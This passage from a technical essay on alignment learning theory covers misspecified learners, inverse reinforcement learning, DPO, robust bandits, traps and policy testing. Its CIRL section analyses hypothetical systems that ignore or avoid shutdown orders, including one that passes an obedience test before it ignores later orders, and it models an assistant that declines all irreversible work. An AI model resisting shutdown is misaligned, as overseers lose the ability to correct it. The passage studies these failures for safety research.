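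½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22,

and from the second it is about 0.51. Each pair of one harmful and one harmless clean-up has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the second. After 50 such pairs, the odds favour the first by (16/9)^50, or about 3 trillion to one. The fair coin that defeated the guardrail was equally far from both hypotheses, so the weights kept swinging. Here one hypothesis is closer, and the learner settles on it for good.

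This false certainty can make a system stop deferring to people. If a harmless clean-up gains 1 and a harmful one loses 2, the true average is a loss of 0.5 per clean-up. With equal weights on its two hypotheses, the assistant expects to lose 0.65 and stops without being told to. After 100 observations, it expects to gain 0.4. If the director now orders it to stop, and it assumes that directors give the right order 99% of the time, the order cuts the odds in favour of continuing by a factor of 99, to about 30 billion to one. Five independent orders in total would still leave the odds above 300 to one.

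### A sign error and a shutdown button

A system can also ignore such an order even if it has learned nothing false from data. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the argument that a system uncertain about what people value has a reason to obey them, because their orders carry information about what they value. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward with incomplete information about what that reward is.

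In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. With probability 10%, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human would do better without the system.

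Now suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has chosen the risky action but before it takes effect. A working system obeys, because the order is strong evidence that θ is 1 and that continuing would be worth −50. The faulty system calculates that continuing is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ, so a shutdown is never the right order. It therefore treats the order as a mistake that reveals nothing about θ, and continues.

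Hard-coding the system to obey shutdown orders solves this version of the problem. The human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system does not take it, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the state in which the button works if it can, because it assigns some probability to the human pressing the button by mistake. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut itself down. A reward equal to what the system would have received by continuing removes the incentive if avoiding the button has a small disadvantage, but not if it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts.

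### Whether a wider prior helps

The earlier theorems on obedience assume that the system has the correct posterior, the probabilities it should hold after seeing the evidence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents Carey's result as a warning about uncertainty that is not appropriately specified. This suggests making the system uncertain about its own design too.

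In Carey's example, the remedy works. Suppose the faulty system gives a 10% probability to having the wrong sign, and assumes that people give the right order 99% of the time. A shutdown order then raises the probability that continuing would lead to a loss of 50 from 5% to about 84%. Its expected loss from continuing is then about 38, so it obeys. It would also obey if it gave a sign error a probability of only 2%.

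Carey objects that a system protected in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and approximations to it can contain errors. His example is a proposed safeguard under which a system follows human orders for a while and then acts independently only if its model predicted those orders well. Suppose a bug makes the system treat a good action and a bad one as the same, and it always carries out the bad one. The human keeps choosing the good action, and the system records a perfect prediction each time. Once it acts independently, it repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the system passes the test and ignores every later shutdown order.

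A wider prior therefore protects against errors that someone thought to include. This is useful because sign errors and wrong parameters are easy to anticipate, but it still relies on the realizability assumption, which now applies to the list of possible errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but leaves open how to ensure that the system has no incentive to disable the module.

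### Errors in the model of human choice

Even if R contains the true reward, a system can draw the wrong conclusions about it from people's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, using a model of how the person chooses. Even when that model is right, the behaviour sometimes provides little information about the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that belief in the true goal can stay below 1 after an action that is also optimal for another goal. For example, suppose both goals start at 50%, the true goal has one optimal action, and the other goal has two, including that one. Seeing the shared action then raises belief in the true goal only to two thirds.

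Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of the person's behavior are harmless given unlimited data. They consider three standard models. In the first, the person always acts optimally. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, the person takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the expected reward of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β is a fixed parameter. In the third, called maximal causal entropy, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. An error is harmless in a weak sense if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

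| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person still takes optimal actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

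Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three, but none is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount rate can yield a badly wrong ranking. In 2022 they had presumed that the ranking would be nearly correct.

This is because very different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a reward function adds 9,000 for entering a certain room and subtracts 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty for leaving counts as 9,000 on entry, so the two terms cancel and the room has no effect on behaviour. A learner that assumes this rate cannot tell whether the true reward contains these terms. But if the person's actual rate is 0.901, the penalty counts as 9,010, and each visit loses 10. If the inferred reward contains these terms and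 all other rewards are around 1, a system that plans with it at the person's rate will mainly act to avoid the room.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors in the model of the environment, except in trivial cases. For small errors in the observed behaviour, they prove that no distance below 1 can be guaranteed under a wide range of behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy.

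These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour, and a method biased towards small rewards would not choose one with terms of 10,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting R could rule out the bad cases, but the true reward must then lie in the restricted class. Developers also cannot simply learn the model of human choice along with the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simple explanations is not enough to recover both from the same behaviour.

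### Direct preference optimization as a projection

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, states that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the person's reward. The older training method has two stages. It fits a reward model to the choices, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the reward, with a penalty for departing from the starting policy π_0. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty.

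Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the stages by treating each policy π as if it stated a reward of its own,

r_π(a) = β ln(π(a) / π_0(a)),

and picking the policy whose implicit reward best explains the choices. If the class contains every possible policy, the result is the same as that of the two-stage method with an accurate reward model. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can express only some rewards.

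Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO returns the expressible reward that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL(p*(a, b) ‖ p_π(a, b)).

Here n(a, b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, p* is the true probability that a person prefers a, and p_π is that probability under the policy's implicit reward. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the rewards the class can express. Like the Bayesian learner, it selects the nearest available hypothesis, but the distance also depends on which pairs the developers compared.

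Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons, so no θ matches the true rewards.

Suppose β = 10 and nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by setting 10θ close to 1. At θ = 0.1, the probability of the first response rises to about 37%, while that of the best response falls to 30%. The average reward drops to about 0.97, so training has made the policy worse than it was at the start, even with unlimited data, perfect optimization and people whose choices fit the model exactly. If most comparisons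 were between the first two responses, θ would be about −0.05 and the average reward would rise to 1.02. Equal numbers of all three comparisons would also move θ in the right direction.

### The proposed repair

The repair, called AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response. Gopalan and colleagues restrict these numbers so that they cannot affect how the two-stage method would change the policy. In the example, that change depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so the added numbers can shift those two by the same amount and the third by any amount. With βθ = −0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 1.5 to the first two gives exactly 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO therefore finds θ = −0.05, the two-stage solution, regardless of the proportions of the comparisons, as long as the data link all three responses. The general proof requires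 a large β, which keeps the trained policy close to the starting one.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on a general set of preferences, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison they report, although another method, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one. These results fit the theory but do not establish why AuxDPO did better, because nobody knows how far the true reward lies from what each network can express.

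The two-stage method, which AuxDPO imitates, makes its own realizability assumption. Gopalan and colleagues note that the method would raise the average reward in their example if its first stage learned the reward accurately. Learning it accurately requires a reward model that can express what people want. Developers who fit a separate reward model can choose a richer class for the reward than for the policy, but the true reward can still lie outside that class.

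## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

So far, every hypothesis has been a complete description of a demonstrator, a reward or the world, so one wrong detail makes it false. Vanessa Kosoy and her co-authors study hypotheses that leave some details open. Each one describes only limits on what the environment can do, and the learner is measured against the best result that someone who knew the true limits could guarantee.

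### Credal sets

A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows how such a hypothesis differs from an ordinary probability. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but value both bets on the second urn less. No single probability explains this. If q is the probability of drawing red from the second urn, the two bets on it are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100, as they do for the first urn, so both bets on the second urn can't be worth less.

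*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses this puzzle to introduce credal sets. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and an agent with a credal set values each option at its lowest expected reward over the set. If the probability of red can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, both bets on the second urn are worth $40. Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not affect these values, because adding mixtures and limits of its members leaves the lowest expected reward unchanged.

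A credal set can contain a truth that precise hypotheses miss. The guardrail's two theories about the fair coin were both wrong, but the credal set of all probabilities of heads from 40% to 60% contains the true value. If heads means harm, the worst-case risk in the set is 60%, which is above the true risk of 50% and never underestimates it. The set would still contain the true probability if someone swapped the coin before each toss, as long as every coin's probability of heads was between 40% and 60%.

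Kosoy and Alexander Appel call the wider theory of learning with such hypotheses infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian learner can give weights to hypotheses, as a Bayesian learner does, but it values an option under each hypothesis by the worst case that hypothesis allows. If two hypotheses have equal weight, and an option guarantees 0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other, the option's value is 0.5.

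### The robust bandit game

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In a robust bandit, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. An adversary stands for everything the hypothesis leaves open. At the start, it picks a true hypothesis h* from a class H that the learner knows. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

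1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner observes an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner earns r(x, y), where r is a known reward function.

The guaranteed value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over h*(x), and V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The learner's regret is

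R_T = T · V* − E[Σ r(x_t, y_t)],

where the sum runs over all rounds. The aim is a regret that grows more slowly than T for every true hypothesis and every adversary.

Suppose there are two arms. Under the true hypothesis, the first has a mean reward between 0.4 and 0.9, and the second has one between 0.5 and 0.6. Their guaranteed values are 0.4 and 0.5, so V* is 0.5. A learner with low regret therefore averages at least about 0.5 a round in the long run, whatever the environment does within these limits, even if the first arm averages 0.9 for a thousand rounds and 0.4 for the next million. But if the first arm always averaged 0.9, a learner that always played the second would have no regret, although it would miss out on at least 0.3 a round on average. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as the downside of the approach.

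With only two arms, an older algorithm called Exp3 avoids that drawback without using any hypotheses. Whatever the rewards, its regret against the best single arm in hindsight is of order √(KT) for K arms over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The second arm would have averaged at least 0.5, so over a million rounds Exp3 averages at least 0.5 minus roughly 0.001. If the first arm always gives 0.9, Exp3 averages nearly 0.9. With a million arms, however, it takes about 10 billion rounds to reduce the shortfall to 0.01 a round, and with infinitely many arms the bound is useless. Hypotheses help in such cases because they connect the arms, so that playing one provides information about others.

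### Limits that follow from equations

In Kosoy's example with infinitely many arms, a system sets the duration of a city's traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema. The expected number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

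Suppose each light has a cycle of 60 seconds. If both roads have a red light for 20 seconds of each cycle, a third of drivers stop and wait 10 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is 3.3 seconds wherever people go. If the red light lasts 10 seconds on the beach road and 30 seconds on the cinema road, the average waits are 0.8 and 7.5 seconds. The worst case for this second setting is that everyone goes to the cinema, so the first setting has the better guarantee, leaving cross traffic aside. Drivers might also change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds a certain length. Methods that need the reward to vary smoothly with the setting would then fail, but Kosoy's method needs only the limits to vary regularly.

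Kosoy proves that regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, is possible for a large family of such problems. In this family, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations on the expected outcome, with a finite number of unknown parameters. The two-arm example is outside this family because its hypotheses are inequalities on the reward and the learner observes nothing else. Kosoy reports that simple problems of that kind often have poor regret bounds, though she does not give the full argument.

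Observing more than the reward can help. Suppose the first arm's mean reward is 0.4 + 0.5u, where u is the average share of easy requests, and the learner observes the share in each round. The equation allows any u from 0 to 1, so the mean reward has the same limits of 0.4 and 0.9.

The regret bound gets worse when the solutions of a hypothesis's equations barely touch the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1, the hypothesis restricts them to a horizontal line, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. At height 0.995, the line crosses the disc from −0.1 to 0.1, so the guaranteed reward is −0.1. At height 1, the line touches the disc at a single point, and the guaranteed reward is 0. An error of 0.005 in the height changes the guaranteed reward by 0.1 here, but by only about 0.00001 near the centre. A parameter S between 0 and 1 measures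 how far the equations are from barely touching the set, and the bound grows with 1/S.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy's theorem limits regret but not computing time. The same is true of the extension by Appel and Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which covers a wider range of decision problems, including reinforcement learning with few enough states to treat each separately. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, presents a case in which learning is also computationally feasible.

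In this case, the arms x fill a ball, the outcomes y fill another ball, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis consists of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

for the mean outcome y, with unknown matrices B and C and an unknown vector d. The combined vector (1, x, y) then lies in an unknown linear subspace L. Without noise, each surprising outcome would reveal a new direction of L. Because outcomes are noisy, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it considers feasible and stretches it as evidence arrives. A simple version works in blocks of n rounds:

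1. Start with a small ball of radius 1/√n as the ellipsoid.
2. For each arm, find the worst mean outcome the ellipsoid allows. Choose the arm for which this worst case is best, unless the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, in which case choose that arm.
3. Play the chosen arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the arm and its average outcome lie outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include them. Return to step 2.

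A block that does not stretch the ellipsoid loses little reward. Its average outcome was inside the ellipsoid, so its average reward was at least the worst case the learner had estimated for the chosen arm. The ellipsoid extends only about 1/√n beyond L, so the estimate for the truly best arm is at least V* minus about 1/√n. The chosen arm had the highest estimate, so its estimate also meets this bound, and the block loses at most about √n over n rounds.

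A block that does stretch the ellipsoid can add regret proportional to n. But each stretch increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n such blocks can occur. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is n + T/√n. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about 20,000 over a million rounds.

The learner never has to identify the true equations. If the adversary avoids some outcomes that L allows, the ellipsoid may never grow in those directions, but this does no harm because the learner never encounters those outcomes.

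The full method treats every outcome in the ball as possible but adds a penalty, scaled by a number λ, that grows with the outcome's distance from the centre as measured by the ellipsoid. It ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. A block of n rounds has regret of about λ + n/λ, and there are about log T blocks, so setting λ = √T gives a total regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do fundamentally better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their T^(2/3) bound to √T after they gave it their notes.

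The learner chooses an arm by maximizing a worst case, which is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite that minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, regardless of how many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

The proven constants are large. For two-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, and the most favourable value S = 1, the 99% confidence bound on the learner's loss over a million rounds is about 155 per round, although the learner cannot lose more than 2 per round. Over a trillion rounds, the bound falls to about 0.58 per round. The theorem shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish how well the method would work over a realistic number of rounds.

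### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. In three of the more general problems, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.

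In one example, Kosoy and Pathak replace the ball of arms with a cube. Each arm assigns a number x_i between −1 and 1 to every point i in a network, and they construct a hypothesis under which the guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all links. This sum is largest when every number is −1 or 1, and it then equals four times the number of links between the points assigned −1 and the points assigned 1. Finding the best arm therefore requires splitting the network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

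The problem is also hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. This limitation is more serious because a simplex is the natural choice when each round has one of finitely many results. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication each month and observes which of three symptoms occur. The probabilities of the eight possible combinations form a point in a simplex. In the third hard problem, the arm can change the coefficients in C.

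Learning can be hard even when it is easy to find the best arm for a known hypothesis. In another construction, the hypothesis specifies a hidden group of points, and the best arm is that group. But the adversary can show the learner the same network every round, and a learner with low regret would then have to find a group of a given size in which every pair of points is linked, which is also NP-hard.

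These are worst-case results, so particular medical or traffic problems may still be manageable. But the results show that a statistical guarantee for robust bandits does not by itself provide a practical method.

### What the learner still assumes

The guarantee requires some hypothesis in H to be true, meaning that the environment stays within that hypothesis's limits in every round. The argument for robust bandits is that a true hypothesis is easier to include in H if it only has to describe part of the environment. A learner can know some limits on what an equally capable opponent will do without a full model of the opponent, which is why Kosoy and Pathak present their work as a response to the grain of truth problem.

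Their class contains a hypothesis that is always true within the setting, because the equations allow every outcome in the ball when every coefficient in B, C and d is zero. The regret bound applies to each true hypothesis in the class, so the learner competes with whichever true hypothesis guarantees the most. Weak hypotheses can therefore serve as a fallback for strong ones. In the two-arm example, suppose the second arm's mean sometimes drops to 0.35. The hypothesis that guaranteed at least 0.5 is then false, but another that guarantees at least 0.3 from both arms may still be true. If H contains it and the learner has low regret for all of H, the guarantee falls to 0.3 instead of disappearing.

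A weak constraint gives a weak guarantee. Under the hypothesis that allows every outcome, the learner is guaranteed only what it could secure if every choice led to the worst possible outcome. Suppose the office assistant has a hypothesis that describes reversible requests accurately but leaves open which irreversible requests the company wants carried out. This hypothesis is true of the company, although no single pair of limits describes the company's wishes. Suppose also that carrying out a wanted request has value 1, carrying out an unwanted one has value −10, and declining has value 0. The guaranteed value of carrying out an irreversible request is then −10, so the assistant declines them all. It keeps the only copy of the contract, but it also does none of the irreversible work the company wants.

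To carry out an irreversible request, the assistant would need a hypothesis under which the company wants requests like it more than 10/11 of the time (about 91%). Someone has to know that this limit is true, so realizability is still a question for the part of the hypothesis that makes the assistant useful. Partial hypotheses are still an improvement, because developers can leave out details they don't know and the assistant then errs on the side of caution. But if an aligned policy must earn at least some threshold, the guarantee establishes alignment only if V* exceeds that threshold by more than the regret per round.

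Robust bandits also assume that the reward is a known function of what the learner observes, which is often false when the reward depends on people's values. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of whether a learner that cannot identify the true reward exactly could at least find lower and upper limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

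### Traps

In a bandit problem, the same arms are available in every round, whatever the learner did before. Many real environments, however, contain traps, states where no later action can recover the lost value. Suppose the assistant has to move the company's records to a new system with one of two commands. One works, and the company earns 1 every day afterward. The other destroys the records, and the company earns 0 every day afterward. The assistant has no evidence beforehand about which command is which.

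Suppose the class contains two complete hypotheses, one for each possibility, so it certainly contains the true environment. If the assistant chooses the first command with probability p, its expected regret over T days is (1 − p)T when the first command is the right one and pT when the second is. One of these is at least T/2, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. More time does not help, because the only informative action may also do irreversible damage. The guarantees for agnostic reinforcement learning avoid this problem only because they assume the learner can restart.

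Partial hypotheses help only if the learner's regret is measured against a lower benchmark. Suppose the assistant can also keep the old system, which earns 0.6 a day. A hypothesis that leaves open which command works then has a guaranteed value of 0.6, and an assistant that keeps the old system has no regret relative to it. But if the class also contains the two complete hypotheses, one of them is true and has a value of 1. The assistant's regret relative to that hypothesis can be as high as 0.4T over T days, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Developers who want low regret relative to every hypothesis in the class must therefore either remove the two complete ones, even though one is true, or give the assistant another source of information, such as a mentor who knows which command is safe.

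UK AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T even if the environment contains traps and may also lie outside the hypothesis class. The institute wants this because a safety guarantee is of little use if one catastrophic action or a slightly wrong model can void it. It says it knows of no prior work on the question.

The institute proposes password-guessing games as a test. Suppose one wrong guess locks an account forever, and the learner's hypothesis class contains every four-digit code. If the evidence rules out all but two codes, a learner that considers them equally likely expects either guess to have a 50% chance of success. But if the real code has five digits, either guess will lock the account. With unlimited attempts, the learner could discover from its failures that its class was wrong, but here it can't try again after a wrong guess.

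Robust bandits address part of the second difficulty, since a hypothesis could leave the code's length unspecified, but they do not address traps. The example with two commands also shows that no algorithm can always compete with someone who knows the true environment, even when that environment is in the class. The kind of algorithm UK AISI wants would therefore have to compete with a weaker benchmark, assume that traps give some warning, or learn from something other than its own trial and error.

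## Testing whether any policy qualifies

A company can use fresh data to test whether an assistant it has trained meets the requirements, without assuming anything about Π. If the assistant fails, the company will want to know whether another policy in Π would meet them. This is harder to determine because it concerns policies that nobody has trained.

### Testing a trained policy

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a guarantee for a simple test of a policy π. The developers draw n requirements from the distribution T, then draw k fresh situations for each requirement from that requirement's distribution. They run π in these situations and accept it only if its average loss is at most the threshold for every requirement.

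Let R(π) be the share of T that π violates by more than a margin γ:

R(π) = P[L_r(π) > τ_r + γ].

If R(π) is above ε, the probability that π passes the test is at most

e^(−nε(1 − e^(−2kγ²))).

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that π violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. Under the theorem, it then needs 600 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all.

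If π violates a requirement by more than 0.1, the chance that 35 examples fail to reveal the violation is at most about one half, by Hoeffding's inequality. If such requirements make up more than 1% of T, each draw exposes a failure with a probability of at least 0.5%. The chance that none of the 600 draws exposes a failure is then at most 0.995^600, or about 5%. Thirty-five examples per requirement are enough because the test does not have to judge every requirement correctly. Developers who find requirements harder to write than examples could instead use 347 requirements with 100 examples each.

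The argument does not use the policy class Π, so it applies to a single neural network and to the mixture that proxy-boosting returns. It holds even if no policy in Π is aligned.

Measuring a policy's shortfall takes far more data than certifying that it is small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also study how much success in training overstates performance, which they define as the average squared violation over T minus the average over the training requirements. Estimating this gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples with their simplest method. A better method saves examples by checking most requirements coarsely and only a few precisely. But they prove that in the worst case the numbers of requirements and examples must both grow with 1/ε², whereas the number of requirements in the pass/fail test grows only with 1/ε.

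### Limits of the test

The developers must finalize the policy before they draw the test requirements. If they test 20 unacceptable candidates in independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Using 1,199 requirements for each candidate lowers the total chance to 5%. If the developers retrain a failed policy and test it on the same requirements, those requirements have become training data and the guarantee no longer applies.

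The requirements must also come from the right distribution. If T consists mostly of near-duplicate requirements about file sizes, a pass is poor evidence that the policy correctly handles files that belong to a lawsuit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest an AI agent could write requirements, but they warn the agent may have the same blind spots as the policy under test.

The test can also reject a policy that meets every requirement. Suppose every threshold is 2% and the policy errs on 1% of situations under each requirement. A single error among 35 examples is an error rate of 2.9%, so the policy has only a 70% chance of passing any one requirement and practically no chance of passing all 600. The developers could instead allow each average to exceed its threshold by 0.05 and use 300 requirements with 1,740 examples each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a policy that meets every requirement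 then has at least a 95% chance of passing, and the original guarantee still holds. This takes 522,000 examples instead of 21,000.

### Proving that no policy qualifies

The oracle in proxy-boosting takes a weight q_i for each of n requirements and returns a policy whose weighted loss is within ξ of the lowest in Π. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use it to train policies, but it can also be used to prove that no policy in Π meets all n requirements. The following derivation combines their oracle with the minimax theorem, a classical result about two-player games, and is not from their paper.

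For any policy π, let the weighted violation be

V(q, π) = Σ q_i (L_i(π) − τ_i).

A policy that meets every requirement has a weighted violation of at most zero, whatever the weights. Suppose that for some weights the oracle returns a policy π̂ with V(q, π̂) > ξ. No policy in Π can have a weighted violation more than ξ below that of π̂, so every π in Π satisfies

V(q, π) ≥ V(q, π̂) − ξ > 0.

Because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, every policy in Π breaks at least one requirement by at least V(q, π̂) − ξ. The same is true of every random mixture of policies in Π, because a mixture's weighted violation is the average of its members' weighted violations. The weights and π̂ together form a certificate of infeasibility.

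The minimax theorem establishes when such weights exist. Imagine that one player chooses the weights to make the weighted violation large, while the other chooses a mixture of policies to make it small. Let v* be the smallest worst violation that any mixture can achieve. The theorem states that

v* = max min V(q, π),

where the maximum runs over all weights and the minimum over Π. If every mixture breaks some requirement by at least v* > 0, some choice of weights therefore gives every policy a weighted violation of at least v*. An oracle with ξ below v* then produces a certificate when it receives those weights.

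The assistant with a single pair of limits provides an example. The company wanted a harm loss of at most 1% and at most 10% of wanted requests declined, but each pair of limits let through the same share f of harmful and wanted requests. With equal weights, a policy that carries out everything has a weighted violation of about −0.035, so there is no certificate. With a weight of 25/26 on harm and 1/26 on refusals, f cancels out, and every policy has a weighted violation of at least

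(25/26)(0.04f − 0.01) + (1/26)(0.9 − f) = 0.025.

The best compromise has f = 7/8, which exceeds both limits by 0.025. An oracle accurate to 0.01 is therefore enough to prove that every pair of limits breaks some requirement by at least 0.015.

Developers must estimate the weighted violation of π̂ from examples. With about 60,000 fresh examples, they can be 95% confident that the estimate is at most 0.01 too high, so an estimate above ξ + 0.01 is enough for a certificate at that confidence level.

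A certificate does not show whether the requirements conflict for every possible rule or only for the policies in Π. Here, using a separate pair of limits for irreversible changes makes the weighted violation negative under the same weights, so a larger class solves the problem.

The certificate also rules out only policies that meet all n requirements. Suppose the company accepts a policy that fails up to 5% of T, and two of the 100 requirements in T contradict each other. The developers can then obtain a certificate even though the class might contain a policy that meets 99% of T and would count as aligned.

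### Boosting without the margin

Proxy-boosting can search for suitable weights because it raises the weight of requirements that recent policies failed. Its guarantee assumes that some policy in Π meets every requirement with a margin. Without this assumption, only the step of the proof that bounds the weighted violation has to change.

Take a mixture whose worst violation is v*. Its weighted violation is at most v* for any weights, and at least one of its members does no worse than the mixture. In every round, the oracle's policy therefore has a weighted violation of at most v* + ξ. The other two steps of the proof work as before, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst violation of the mixture that boosting returns is at most

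v* + ξ + ln(n)/(λB) + λ/2 + 2√(ln((n + 1)/δ)/(2B)).

Here B is the number of rounds and λ is the step size. With λ = √(2 ln(n)/B), the last three terms shrink as 1/√B. For 100 requirements, δ = 0.01 and 29,500 rounds, they add up to about 0.043. No mixture can have a worst violation below v*, so boosting comes close to the best available compromise even when Π contains no aligned policy.

The same run also produces a certificate if v* is above ξ + 0.043. The returned mixture's worst violation is at least v*, and the proof shows that it exceeds the average weighted violation over the rounds by at most 0.043. So in some round the weighted violation is at least v* − 0.043, which is above ξ, and that round's weights and policy form a certificate. If v* is below −(ξ + 0.043), the returned mixture meets every requirement. If v* is between these two values, the run may be inconclusive.

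A mixture of policies can meet requirements that none of its members meets. Suppose two requirements each allow an error rate of 50%. One policy always fails the first and never the second, and another does the reverse. Neither policy qualifies alone, but choosing between them with equal probability meets both requirements, so no certificate can exist. Developers who need a single policy therefore cannot infer from the lack of a certificate that Π contains one that qualifies.

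### When training fails

A certificate is only as reliable as the value of ξ. A training run gives an upper bound on the lowest weighted violation that any policy in the class can achieve. To conclude that the minimum is not much lower, developers need to know how far above it the run's violation can be.

The developers can test whether any of the million pairs of limits qualifies by drawing about 382,000 examples, choosing requirements according to the weights, and checking every pair on them. The agnostic sample bound then gives ξ = 0.01 with 99% confidence. Nobody has a comparable bound for large neural networks, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only assume one.

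Suppose gradient descent returns a network with a weighted violation of 0.03. If ξ is 0.01, no network in the class meets every requirement. But if ξ is really 0.05, one might, and the oracle may have failed to find it. Tiegel's halfspaces are an extreme case, because efficient training may never find them.

Developers can look for weaknesses in the training method by giving it a problem with a known solution. They could treat one network's decisions as correct and train another network with the same architecture to reproduce them. The class then contains a perfect policy, so any error must come from the data or the training procedure. Good results would be encouraging, but the method could still fail on the company's actual requirements.

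### Algorithms that can return no solution

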